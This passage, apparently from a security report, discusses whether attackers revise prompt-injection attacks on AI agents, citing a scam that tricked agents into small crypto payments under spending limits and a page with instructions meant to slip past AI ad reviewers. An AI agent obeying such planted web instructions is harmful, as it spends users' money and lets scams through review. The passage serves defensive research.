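Competition participants constantly revise their attacks, but reports from live websites show much less revision. Google found mostly simple, isolated experiments. The operator of the payment scam reused one idea on several sites, which shows persistence but not that anyone revised the text after studying an agent's failures.

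Some attackers seem to plan around defences. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, says the scammer may have kept the payments small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam page with instructions meant to get it past AI systems that review advertisements. Neither report shows an attacker revising an attack after it failed.

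Adaptation would be hard for outsiders to detect in any case. A scan of webpages finds the version an attacker published, but not the drafts the attacker tested beforehand on a private copy of the agent. Investigators would need successive versions of the same attack and records of how agents responded to each. The companies that run the agents are in the best position to collect both.
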